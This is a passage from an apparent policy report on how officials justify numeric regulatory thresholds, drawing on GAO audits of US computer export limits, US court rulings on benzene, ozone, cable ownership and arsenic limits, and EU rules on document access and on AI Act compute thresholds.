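An AI company could make a similar argument about training compute. Whether a model exceeds 10^25 can depend on whether the Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. The AI Act allows the Commission to set methods for calculating compute in a delegated act, but in 2025 the Commission described its method in non-binding guidelines. The company's case would be weaker than Meta's, because the Digital Services Act requires a delegated act for the fee method, while the AI Act only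 permits one for compute. If the company won anyway, the Commission could adopt the same method in a delegated act. It would then have to state its reasons, and Parliament and the Council could object.

### Asking for the papers

When Afton asked for the evidence on MMT, it used Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Anyone who lives in the EU, and any company with a registered office there, can ask the Parliament, Council or Commission for a document without saying why. The institution normally has 15 working days to reply. It can refuse if disclosure would, for example, harm public security or a company's commercial interests. It can also refuse if disclosure would seriously harm its own decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The right covers only documents an institution already holds, so nobody can use it to make officials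 write down a reason they never recorded.

Many of the Council's papers are marked "LIMITE", including the November 2023 draft with the 10^26 threshold. The marking restricts distribution but is not a security classification. Officials can share these papers within the Council, the Commission and national governments, but they don't publish them automatically. If someone requests one, the Council has to consider whether a legal exception applies. The Council has since put the November draft on its website.

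The papers closest to the final bargain are the four-column tables that Parliament, the Council and the Commission use in "trilogues", the closed meetings where they negotiate laws. The first three columns contain the Commission's proposal and the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the fourth contains the provisional compromise. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked Parliament for the tables from ongoing negotiations. Parliament withheld the fourth column of two tables about Europol, the EU's police agency, arguing that publication would expose negotiators to outside pressure.

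In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court annulled Parliament's refusal to release the tables. The judges held that there is no general presumption against releasing them and that public reaction to a draft law is a normal part of democracy. Parliament can still refuse in a particular case, but it must show a specific and foreseeable harm to the negotiations. The Europol law was almost two years old by the time of the ruling, too late for the papers to help anyone influence it, but such a delay would hardly matter to someone reviewing a threshold in 2035.

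A reviewer could use the same right to ask for every version of the AI Act's table from December 2023. The fourth column may show when 10^26 became 10^25 and what else changed with it. It is unlikely to show why, because negotiators use it to agree on wording. The three institutions do not produce joint minutes of trilogues, and much of the argument happens in corridors or in separate meetings during breaks. If anyone wrote down the reason for the lower number, it is probably in an assistant's notes or in a diplomat's report to a national capital. The assistant may have thrown the notes away. A reviewer may be able to get the diplomat's report under that country's access law, which could allow more or less access than the EU's.

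### When the Commission skips the impact assessment

The Commission's own rules for preparing laws, called "Better Regulation", require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a choice between policies. Officials can skip the assessment for "political urgency", which the rules don't define. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't issue binding orders, looked into three proposals for which officials had skipped it on that ground. The proposals were to loosen companies' duties to check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses, to strengthen the law on migrant smuggling, and to relax environmental conditions on farm subsidies.

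The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), published that November, found maladministration. For the proposal on companies, the Commission produced an email in which a senior official asked for a "Staff Working Document" without giving a reason. Staff understood this to mean that they should not prepare a full impact assessment. For the other two proposals, the Commission produced no written decision. It argued that political leaders had approved later steps and so must have approved the exemption.

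When officials skip an impact assessment, they are supposed to publish a shorter analysis of the evidence within three months. The analysis for the farm proposal appeared more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after it had become law. The Commission's other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal about companies.

The Commission answered that its rules were not legally binding, that all three proposals were urgent and that it had enough evidence. Farmers' protests had partly turned violent, and Parliament and the Council adopted the farm proposal within two months, almost unchanged. This is decent evidence that they agreed it was urgent, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the Commission's evidence, since they voted before the analysis was available. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission sometimes has to act quickly,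 but replied that the public can expect it to follow its published rules, or at least explain why it hasn't.

In February 2026 the Commission promised to record exemptions and justify them in the memorandum that accompanies each proposal. In April it listed what can make a proposal urgent: a crisis, the consequences of waiting, a legal deadline, or "political context creating a need for urgent action". The organisations that had complained said this was too vague.

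The European Ombudsman partly agreed. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she closed the cases in June but warned that "political context" could let the Commission treat its own priorities as emergencies. She also noted that the promise to keep records seemed to cover only exemptions that departments request from their superiors, whereas in all three cases the instruction had come from senior levels.

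Six days before the Ombudsman made her recommendation, the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act, also without an impact assessment. In its April plan, the Commission created a category of "targeted initiatives", which make an existing law work better without significantly altering its objectives. A proposal to change the AI Act's compute threshold could fit that description even if it released dozens of companies from their duties. The Ombudsman wrote that it was still unclear how far the usual requirements would apply to such initiatives, and she plans to look at the question again once the Commission has revised its rules.

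## What happened when earlier limits on computer speed were audited?

American courts have little power to review the reasons behind export controls, but Congress can send its own auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office. Between 1998 and 2006, the GAO repeatedly examined limits on how fast a computer American companies could sell abroad without a licence. These limits are the closest precedent for today's compute thresholds.

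### How the limits worked

The government wanted to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes without costing American manufacturers too many sales. It measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated this rating from a machine's design, so it indicated raw speed rather than how well the machine would do a particular job. A desktop PC with one of Intel's Pentium II chips rated about 408 MTOPS in 1998.

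A GAO official testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) that the government controlled exports of computers rated at 195 MTOPS as recently as 1993. It then raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them to advances in computing.

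President Clinton announced a broader relaxation in October 1995. From January 1996, the limit depended on which of four tiers the buyer's country was in.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 (106 countries) | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
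| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Virtual ban on exports |

Most of the later argument was about tier 3.

### The Stanford study and the missing reason for 2,000

Officials took much of their evidence from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The researchers extended their method in a 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They looked for a range of thresholds at which certain premises held, including that countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes and that the government could effectively control the machines.

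A 1995 study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread by 1997. It also found that many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. These findings explain the civilian limit of 7,000 and probably the tier 2 limit of 10,000, but not the limit of 2,000.

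The GAO examined the decision after exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford researchers had offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The researchers had argued, for example, that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, partly because manufacturers lost track of machines that customers replaced. They thought tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. They also called the cost of preventing leaks intolerable without estimating it.

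The researchers had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers either, although this was part of their assignment. Their lead author told GAO that the government did not collect enough data. Scientists at the national weapons laboratories did have some information on how high-speed computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but the officials who set the limits did not use it. The Department of Energy finished a study in June 1998, more than two years after the new limits took effect. The department concluded that India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, a range that includes the limit of 2,000.

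When GAO asked why the limit for military buyers was 2,000, officials could neither explain it nor produce any documents about it. The number looked odd because their own study had concluded that computers twice as fast could not be controlled. Perhaps they didn't want American companies to knowingly equip a weapons laboratory, even with a machine it could buy elsewhere. That would be a respectable reason, and it wouldn't depend on forecasts about the computer market. The explanation may also have been in the files of the National Security Council, which refused to give the auditors its data and analyses.

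The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War". It said the decision reflected rapid technological change and the fact that fast computers were widely available, hard to control and of limited military importance. GAO asked for the research behind the claim of limited military importance and received none. The Defense Department, whose own list of critical technologies included high-performance computing, said the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that the study was the only one they consistently cited.

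None of this showed that the limits were wrong. The GAO official told the Senate committee that his office had evaluated how the administration made its decision but had not tried to determine the right threshold.

### The three points Congress required

Before this audit came out, Congress had already required the president to justify any change to the tier 3 limits in a report. It did so in November 1997, after learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons centres had obtained American supercomputers. The report had to address at least three points: how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries, all potential military uses of computers at the new limit, and how those uses would affect American national security.

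The point about availability concerns whether the old limit still does any good, while those about military uses and security concern what harm a higher limit might do. An administration that failed to address the last two could still be right to raise a limit that had stopped working, but Congress would not know what harm might result.

The White House sent Congress a report with each increase.

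| Change announced | New limit for tier 3 | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers | Expected speed of computers with eight and four Intel processors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Industry forecasts of mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | An eight-processor computer expected in early 2001 |
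| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Steps not documented |

### "Widely available"

The 1999 limits are much easier to reconstruct than the 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS. Officials told the auditors that the 12,300 limit was the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors due in mid-2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reproduces Intel's estimate for that machine, which was 12,251 MTOPS. Intel's estimate for a four-processor version was 6,250, just below the new military limit.

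The White House justified these limits by claiming that such computers would be so "widely available" that nobody could control them, but neither it nor any export law or regulation defined the term. The Defense Department wrote that manufacturers would produce these machines in the millions. But Defense had used an industry study that forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. Whether 200,000 machines are too many to control depends on what "control" means, but buyers of the larger machines had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors, which gave the manufacturer some chance to keep track of the machines.

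GAO recommended that Commerce define "widely available" and "controllability". Commerce answered that the terms required judgment and that it would explore definitions when Congress renewed the main export law.

On national security, the White House wrote mostly about the importance of a healthy American computer industry. Commerce and Defense defended this focus, arguing that the armed forces relied on that industry and that it needed foreign sales to stay ahead. The argument is reasonable but doesn't answer Congress's question about what other countries' armed forces might do with the computers. It also needed supporting figures, and GAO pointed out that only 6 percent of exported high-performance computers had gone to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997.

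### A measure that officials called outdated

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that officials and industry representatives no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure of a computer's performance. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored other factors, such as how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. At a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department, experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A limit as exact as 12,300 MTOPS therefore implied more precision than the measure had.

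The bigger problem was clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one task. The government controlled individual machines, but by 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. The White House discussed clustering in its 2000 reports but did not mention this figure. Including it would have strengthened the case that a limit of 28,000 MTOPS was too low, but it would also have shown that the controls did not work.

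The White House's August report mentioned only 22 military applications, while the Stanford researchers' 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers below the new limit. The Defense officials responsible told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review and had picked three of the study's ten categories.

The auditors collected 12 ideas for improving the controls. One was to require licences for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful, which resembles Hooker's proposal to tie AI thresholds to a percentile of new models. The auditors recommended that a panel of experts compare the options. Commerce and Defense said they were already studying the matter, but could not show GAO any documents about such a study.

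Three weeks later, President Clinton tripled the limit to 85,000. This time the White House counted clusters, including ones that didn't exist yet but were expected to by the end of the year. Westin (2001), a GAO managing director, told the Senate in *Export Controls* that this addressed availability but not the other two points. The White House had not told Congress that computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study.

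Officials had also removed a useful source of evidence. Until then, exporters had to notify Commerce of sales to tier 3 countries above a second, generally lower limit. They completed 3,764 notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Commerce asked for a licence application in 204 of these cases, and 165 of those applications did not lead to a licence. Setting both limits at 85,000 ended this routine check on smaller machines and the record of how many doubtful sales it caught.

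Despite all this, MTOPS remained in use, partly because Congress had written it into the 1997 law. Officials who wanted a better measure could say that the law prevented them from adopting one, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) suggested that they ask Congress to change it.

### One firm out of ten

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had the weakest justification. The Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. The auditors contacted all ten. As of May, only Unisys was producing one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine.

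Commerce had got its information from the computer industry. A coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs, had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. Yet Commerce's own data showed a very small market. In 2001 it received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one.

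Defense officials said the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. That could mean that the limit exposed nearly everything worth protecting, or that fast computers mattered little to most military work. Assessing the effect on national security would have required determining which was true.

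In its reply to GAO, Commerce defended the review as thorough but conceded that the market for these machines "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". It argued that the points Congress had required were static and ignored clustering, and it quoted GAO's finding from 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective.

The State Department accepted that the analysis had shortcomings but thought the conclusion was right, because fast computers "can no longer be controlled effectively". It noted that two American nuclear weapons laboratories were replacing large central computers with networks of smaller ones.

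State's argument about clustering is serious. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run, and cited an October 2001 Defense study that reached a similar conclusion. Defense officials disagreed with one another about whether clusters had made the controls useless. But the White House had not based the limit of 190,000 on clustering, so State was justifying the limit after the fact. If the White House had used the clustering argument in the report, Congress could have learned that the government's experts disagreed.

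### Plenty of data, but no steps

Commerce finally convened a panel of experts in 2004. They replaced MTOPS with a new formula that gives speed in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of operations per second adjusted for the type of machine. In February 2006 President Bush set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

Officials had done far more research this time. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a working group had compared data from government, industry, universities and intelligence agencies. It had also looked at 94 computers that the government used for military and nuclear research, and consulted Japan, the only other producer of such machines. The auditors still could not tell why the group had chosen 0.75 over the other limits it considered, because nobody had recorded how it got from the data to that figure. Commerce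 called the review rigorous, and it may well have been, but outsiders could not check.

Defense also said, with some justification, that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so fast. The 1998 study listed 194 uses, and by 2001 Defense had information suggesting there were 300 to 500. Officials could probably never fully meet a requirement to address "all potential uses," and a shorter list of the most worrying uses might have produced more analysis. But as GAO replied, the administration had neither told Congress that the task was impractical nor asked it to change the law.

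### What the audits changed

The audits exposed missing reasons, false forecasts and undefined terms that Congress would otherwise have had trouble finding. They also led to the panel that replaced MTOPS, though the panel met more than three years after the GAO first recommended it. The reporting requirement may also have helped, because officials could trace most of the later limits to a particular product or forecast.

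The GAO could criticise a new limit but not block it, and an administration that gave poor reasons for one faced no consequences. By 2006 the executive branch had still not followed the GAO's recommendations to assess the security risks of these exports and work out what countermeasures they might require. In 2002 the GAO had also suggested that Congress consider making full compliance with the law a condition of any further change. It now lists that suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

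The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, but ordinary computers were improving about as fast. The PC rated at 408 MTOPS in 1998 had a successor in early 2001 that Westin rated at about 4,000, roughly a tenfold rise in two and a half years. At that rate, speeds grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years. A desktop PC in 2001 was twice as fast as the 1996 limit for military buyers, so some large increase was unavoidable. The audits showed that officials had not justified the particular increases they chose or said what the downsides would be.

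### How far the comparison with training compute goes

AI thresholds face even stronger pressure from growth than the MTOPS limits did. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, it increases a thousandfold in five years. Officials will have to revisit a fixed number often, and each time they will be tempted to move it just above whatever the industry expects to build next. Like the MTOPS limits, compute thresholds also rely on a technical proxy that legislators have written into law, and it may stay there after experts lose confidence in it.

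MTOPS limits and training compute thresholds fail in different ways. The government applied the MTOPS limits to one machine at a time, so buyers could get around them by linking several machines. Spreading a training run over more chips doesn't reduce its total compute, but better algorithms or computation after training can keep a capable model below the threshold.

The best argument for raising the export limits is that refusing to sell a computer achieves little once the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. This argument works poorly for AI, because a duty to test models or report incidents still serves its purpose when many companies build models above the threshold, and it may matter more. An official who wants to raise an AI threshold because models above it have become common would still have to show that those models are safe enough to exempt, or that supervising them all costs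 too much.

An auditor would also find it harder to check the facts behind an AI compute threshold. The GAO could disprove the 2002 forecast by asking ten companies what they sold. Developers don't always publish how much compute they used to train a model, so an auditor counting the models trained with more than 10^26 operations would need access to developers' records or would have to rely on outside estimates.

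## How have disputes over other regulatory numbers turned on the record?

Congress's auditors could criticise the limits on computer speed but had no power to overturn them. American judges can overturn most regulations, and they struck down limits on benzene in workplaces and on the size of cable companies because the regulators had not justified them. Limits on ozone and arsenic survived similar challenges in court. Europe's ceiling on budget deficits has lasted more than thirty years, although the officials who chose it wrote down hardly any reasons for it.

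### Benzene at 1 part per million

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and workers who inhale a lot of it are more likely to develop leukaemia. From 1971 the US government limited their exposure to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours, a figure it took from a voluntary standard. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 ppm. The oil industry and other affected industries challenged the new limit in court.

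OSHA's explanation filled 184 printed pages. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that much of it was about exposures well above 10 ppm. That evidence showed that the old limit was reasonable, but it did not directly support a lower one. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to leukaemia below 10 ppm. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, and those three workers had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers warned that all three had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals, and they had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure.

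OSHA actually based the limit on a general policy for carcinogens, which assumed that no exposure was safe unless somebody proved otherwise and set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the new limit, it therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was feasible, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA didn't follow the policy very strictly. It started from 1 ppm partly because ordinary outdoor air can contain up to 0.5 ppm, and it applied the same limit to every industry for administrative convenience, although some unions thought certain industries could go much lower.

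Five justices voted against the limit. Four of them, including Stevens, read the statute as requiring OSHA to first find that exposure at 10 ppm posed a "significant" risk. They allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions and did not demand scientific certainty. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

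OSHA already had an estimate it could have used. An industry witness had calculated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA rejected the estimate without offering its own. Stevens could not tell whether it thought the true number was higher, thought two deaths were enough to justify the limit, or thought the number didn't matter. If OSHA had said which, the justices would at least have had a finding to review.

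The agency had calculated the costs in much more detail. They ranged from $1,390 per worker in rubber factories to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

In 1987 OSHA adopted 1 ppm again. This time it estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. The industry's figure was far lower, partly because most workers already breathed much less than 10 ppm. The limit was now better justified, but workers had waited nine years for it. Justice Marshall, who dissented in 1980, had feared that demanding such findings would prevent agencies from acting while the science was incomplete. The delay lends some support to his objection, although OSHA might have avoided most of it by making a rough estimate in 1978.

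### Ozone at 0.08 parts per million

In July 1997 the EPA set a new limit for ozone in outdoor air, 0.08 ppm averaged over eight hours. Its scientific advisers had said that no "bright line" made one of the options clearly safer than the others. The EPA gave three main reasons for not choosing 0.07 ppm: the health effects at that level were less certain and mostly temporary, none of the advisers had supported going below 0.08, and 0.07 was closer to natural ozone levels in some places.

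Industry groups sued, and in May 1999 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA by two votes to one. According to EPA (1999), the judges found the agency's factors reasonable but held that it had "articulated no 'intelligible principle'" for applying them. Harm from ozone generally becomes less certain and less severe as the level falls, so the EPA's first reason would favour 0.09 over 0.08 just as it favoured 0.08 over 0.07. The majority concluded that the EPA had interpreted the law so loosely that Congress had in effect handed the agency its power to legislate.

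The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision in February 2001. The justices held that Congress had given enough guidance by asking for a standard sufficient to protect public health but no stricter than necessary. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*, they also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance in setting these limits. The EPA therefore had to justify stopping at 0.08 on health grounds alone. This made the record harder to write, because rising cost is the most natural reason to stop at one number rather than the next.

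The justices had decided only that the law was constitutional. Environmental Law Reporter's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA* (2002) notes that they left open whether the EPA had used its discretion reasonably, and the case went back to the same three judges. In March 2002 the judges rejected all the remaining challenges, according to the Department of Justice. They reasoned that the EPA, by rejecting lower limits, had shown that it understood its duty to go no lower than necessary, according to FindLaw's *American Trucking Ass'ns, Inc. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2002). The agency's discussion of the alternatives had failed to satisfy two of the judges in 1999, but it helped the agency win in 2002.

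A better record probably wouldn't have changed the number, but it might have shortened the dispute. The EPA had estimated how many children would suffer breathing problems under different limits. It could also have recorded how large a difference in those estimates would have persuaded it to choose 0.07. It also gave the limit to only two decimal places, so a city with a reading of 0.084 could round down to 0.08 and pass. The EPA fixed this in 2008, when it set a limit of 0.075.

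The court found one gap in the evidence. The EPA had refused to consider a benefit of ground-level ozone, which blocks some ultraviolet light. After the ruling, the agency considered this benefit and kept the limit.

### Cable companies at 30 percent

In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to limit the size of cable companies so that none could unfairly keep new channels from reaching viewers. The FCC set the limit at 30 percent in 1993. Over the next fifteen years it changed its formula twice and arrived at 30 percent each time.

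In its 1999 version, the FCC estimated that a new channel needed 15 million viewers to survive, which it rounded up to 20 percent of the market. It also assumed that a channel would reach only half the subscribers of the companies that agreed to carry it. The channel therefore needed access to companies serving 40 percent of the market:

0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

If the largest company refused to carry the channel, the channel could still survive as long as that company had no more than 60 percent. The commission arrived at 30 percent instead by supposing that the two largest companies might both refuse, which would still leave 40 percent (100 − 30 − 30).

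In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Williams (2001) found no evidence that cable companies were colluding or likely to collude. He also held that Congress had not authorised the commission to protect channels from cable companies that each decided independently not to carry them. On this record, he wrote, the commission could justify a cap of 60 percent but nothing lower. The judges required more evidence than usual because the cap restricted speech. They returned the cap to the commission and told it to consider competition from satellite television.

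In 2008 the FCC dropped the assumption about two companies and updated its figures. It now estimated that a channel needed 19.03 million of about 96 million subscribers, and would reach only 27.42 percent of the subscribers of a company that carried it:

(19.03 ÷ 96) ÷ 0.2742 ≈ 0.72

The commission calculated that a channel needed access to 70 percent of the market, which left 30 percent for the largest company. Nearly all of the change came from the share of a company's subscribers that a channel was assumed to reach. If that share were still half, the channel would need access to about 40 percent of the market and the cap would be about 60 percent.

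Judge Ginsburg (2009), in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, found the lower reach surprising because cable systems had room for many more channels than in 1999. The FCC had also used the survival of channels between 1984 and 2001 to estimate how many viewers a channel needed, even though satellite companies had increased their share of subscribers from 18 to 33 percent in the six years before the new rule. It called adjusting for satellite competition "quite difficult" and argued that customers were reluctant to switch, but the record contained evidence that almost half of satellite customers had previously had cable. The court struck down the cap instead of giving the FCC a third chance to justify it.

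The FCC's problem was that it had replaced its main argument and still reached the same cap, because one input had moved just far enough to make up for the change. Reaching the same number twice isn't suspicious in itself, and OSHA did so with benzene. But if the FCC had published the cap that each combination of assumptions produced, readers would have seen how much depended on that input, and the commission might have chosen a cap nearer 60 percent. The practical stakes were modest. Only Comcast was close to the limit, with about 25 percent of subscribers, according to Next TV's *Court Rejects 30% Cap*.

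The meaning of "30 percent" had also changed. In 1999 the FCC switched from counting the homes a cable company could serve to counting subscribers, including satellite subscribers. A company with no satellite customers could then have 36.7 percent of all cable subscribers and still comply.

Williams also reviewed a second limit, which let a cable company fill at most 40 percent of its channels with programmes from its own affiliates. He accepted that any numerical line involves "some inescapable residue of arbitrariness" and that nobody could prove 40 better than 39 or 41. But he wanted the FCC to explain why 50 was too high and 30 too low, and it had written only that it believed 40 percent was appropriate to balance its goals.

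### Eight voices

In 1999 the FCC relaxed a 1964 rule against owning two television stations with overlapping signals. A company could own two in the same market if one of them ranked outside the top four and the market still had at least eight independently owned stations, which the commission called "voices".

The FCC had originally suggested six, enough for the four big networks and two independents, and calculated that this would permit mergers in 38 of the 50 largest markets. Commenters suggested anything from seven to ten. The FCC chose eight, which it said struck "an appropriate balance" between efficiency and diversity. Judge Rogers (2002), in *Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, cites no comparable reason or estimate for eight.

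Rogers did not decide whether eight was a reasonable number, because that depended on what counted as a voice. In the same order, the FCC had counted radio stations, the larger daily newspapers and cable (as one voice per market) in its rule for companies that owned both radio and television stations. In its rule on owning two television stations, it counted only television stations.

The commission justified the narrower count by claiming that broadcast television was most Americans' main source of news. It relied on a survey in which nearly 70 percent of adults said they got most of their news from television, but the researchers had not separated broadcast from cable news. Commenters on the rule had also cited a journal article as showing that more than 70 percent of the public depended on "broadcast" television for "local" news. Rogers checked the article and found neither word in the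 relevant sentence.

The FCC's other reason was that it did not yet know how far cable and other media could replace broadcast stations. This uncertainty was a poor reason for keeping the rule, because Congress had told the commission to repeal or modify any ownership rule that was no longer necessary. It might have been enough under a different statute. At the hearing, the commission's lawyer added that a fifth of viewers had no cable. Rogers replied that such considerations had not stopped the commission from counting cable in the other rule.

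The court sent the rule back to the FCC without striking it down. Judge Sentelle, who would have struck it down, complained that the FCC had never indicated how much diversity was enough. Another appeals court then ordered the FCC to keep applying the test, according to TV Technology's *Sinclair questions appeals court media ownership ruling on “eight-voices” duopoly test*. The FCC later voted to keep it. Sinclair, the broadcaster that had sued, protested that the FCC had neither justified nor abandoned the test, as Benton's *Sinclair's Media Ownership Challenge Stays in Ninth Circuit* reported. The FCC abolished the test in 2017, and after another lawsuit the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2021.

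If the commission had put its two definitions side by side in 1999, it would have had to explain the difference or remove it. There may have been a good explanation, since the two rules dealt with different kinds of merger. If the commission had counted newspapers and cable in both definitions, it would have needed a number higher than eight to keep the same number of television stations.

### Arsenic at 10 parts per billion

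For decades American water companies could supply water with up to 50 parts per billion (ppb) of arsenic, which causes several kinds of cancer. In June 2000 the EPA proposed a limit of 5 ppb and asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20. It chose 10 in January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration. The agency thought 3 ppb was technically feasible, but the law allowed a looser limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one did not justify its costs. The EPA published its estimates of the costs and benefits of all four options in the preamble to the rule.

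| Limit | Yearly cost | Yearly benefits the EPA could value in dollars | Bladder and lung cancers avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ppb | $698–792 million | $214–491 million | 57–138 |
| 5 ppb | $415–472 million | $191–356 million | 51–100 |
| 10 ppb | $180–206 million | $140–198 million | 37–56 |
| 20 ppb | $67–77 million | $66–75 million | 19–20 |

Tightening the limit from 10 to 5 would have added at least $235 million in costs and at most about $158 million in benefits, a clear reason to reject 5. The choice between 10 and 20 is closer, because tightening from 20 to 10 added $113–129 million in costs and $74–123 million in benefits. The EPA argued that tightening to 10 had other benefits it could not value, including fewer cases of other cancers and of heart disease, but a critic could accept all of the agency's figures and still prefer 20.

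In March 2001 the EPA's new administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, suspended the rule. She asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the health risks, a council of drinking-water experts to review the costs, and the agency's own Science Advisory Board to review the benefits. The academy's panel concluded that the cancer risks were higher than the EPA had estimated, and the council found the cost estimate credible. The advisory board criticised the agency for making the benefits look larger by ignoring the delay between drinking cleaner water and avoiding a cancer. Whitman kept the limit at 10 ppb that October.

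Each group could examine one part of the argument because the EPA had set out health risks, costs and benefits separately. Whitman was also under heavy political pressure not to weaken the limit, so the record doesn't fully explain the outcome. A better record would have included the delay. It could also have stated how much the unmeasured benefits had to be worth to justify choosing a limit of 10 over 20. On the least favourable figures, that was about $55 million a year, and the academy could have assessed whether that was plausible.

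### Europe's 3 percent deficit ceiling

EU governments are supposed to keep their yearly budget deficits at or below 3 percent of gross domestic product. The figure comes from a protocol to the 1992 Maastricht Treaty, in which the governments gave no reason for it.

The best-known explanation of the 3 percent deficit ceiling comes from Guy Abeille, a former French budget ministry official. In a 2010 article for the newspaper *La Tribune*, he recalled that in 1981 President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule for resisting his ministers' requests for money. Abeille and a colleague decided to express the deficit as a share of GDP, largely because it sounded like economics. A ceiling of 1 percent was unachievable and 2 percent would have been uncomfortably tight, so they chose 3. He later told *Le Parisien* that the choice had taken less than an hour and had no theory behind it.

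Abeille was there, but he wrote his account almost thirty years later. It also explains only a French budget rule from 1981, not why a dozen governments put the same number in a treaty ten years later. The French may have brought the number to the negotiations, and the others may have accepted it for their own reasons.

Economists often point to a piece of arithmetic. If a government runs the same deficit every year, as a share of GDP, its debt eventually settles at roughly this level:

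debt ÷ GDP ≈ (deficit ÷ GDP) ÷ growth rate of GDP in money terms

With a deficit of 3 percent of GDP and growth of 5 percent, including inflation, debt settles at about 60 percent of GDP, which is the treaty's other limit and was close to the member states' average debt at the time. If the negotiators reasoned this way, the case for the 3 percent ceiling depends on growth, because at 3 percent growth the same deficit leads to debt of about 100 percent of GDP. If they simply borrowed a convenient French number, slower growth doesn't undermine their reasoning, which never relied on a growth rate.

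The 3 percent ceiling has survived several crises. In November 2003 finance ministers suspended disciplinary proceedings against France and Germany, which had exceeded it. The Court of Justice annulled that decision the following year because the ministers had not followed the required procedure, so it did not have to decide whether 3 percent was sensible. Governments have since rewritten the surrounding rules several times, most recently in 2024, but have kept the ceiling.

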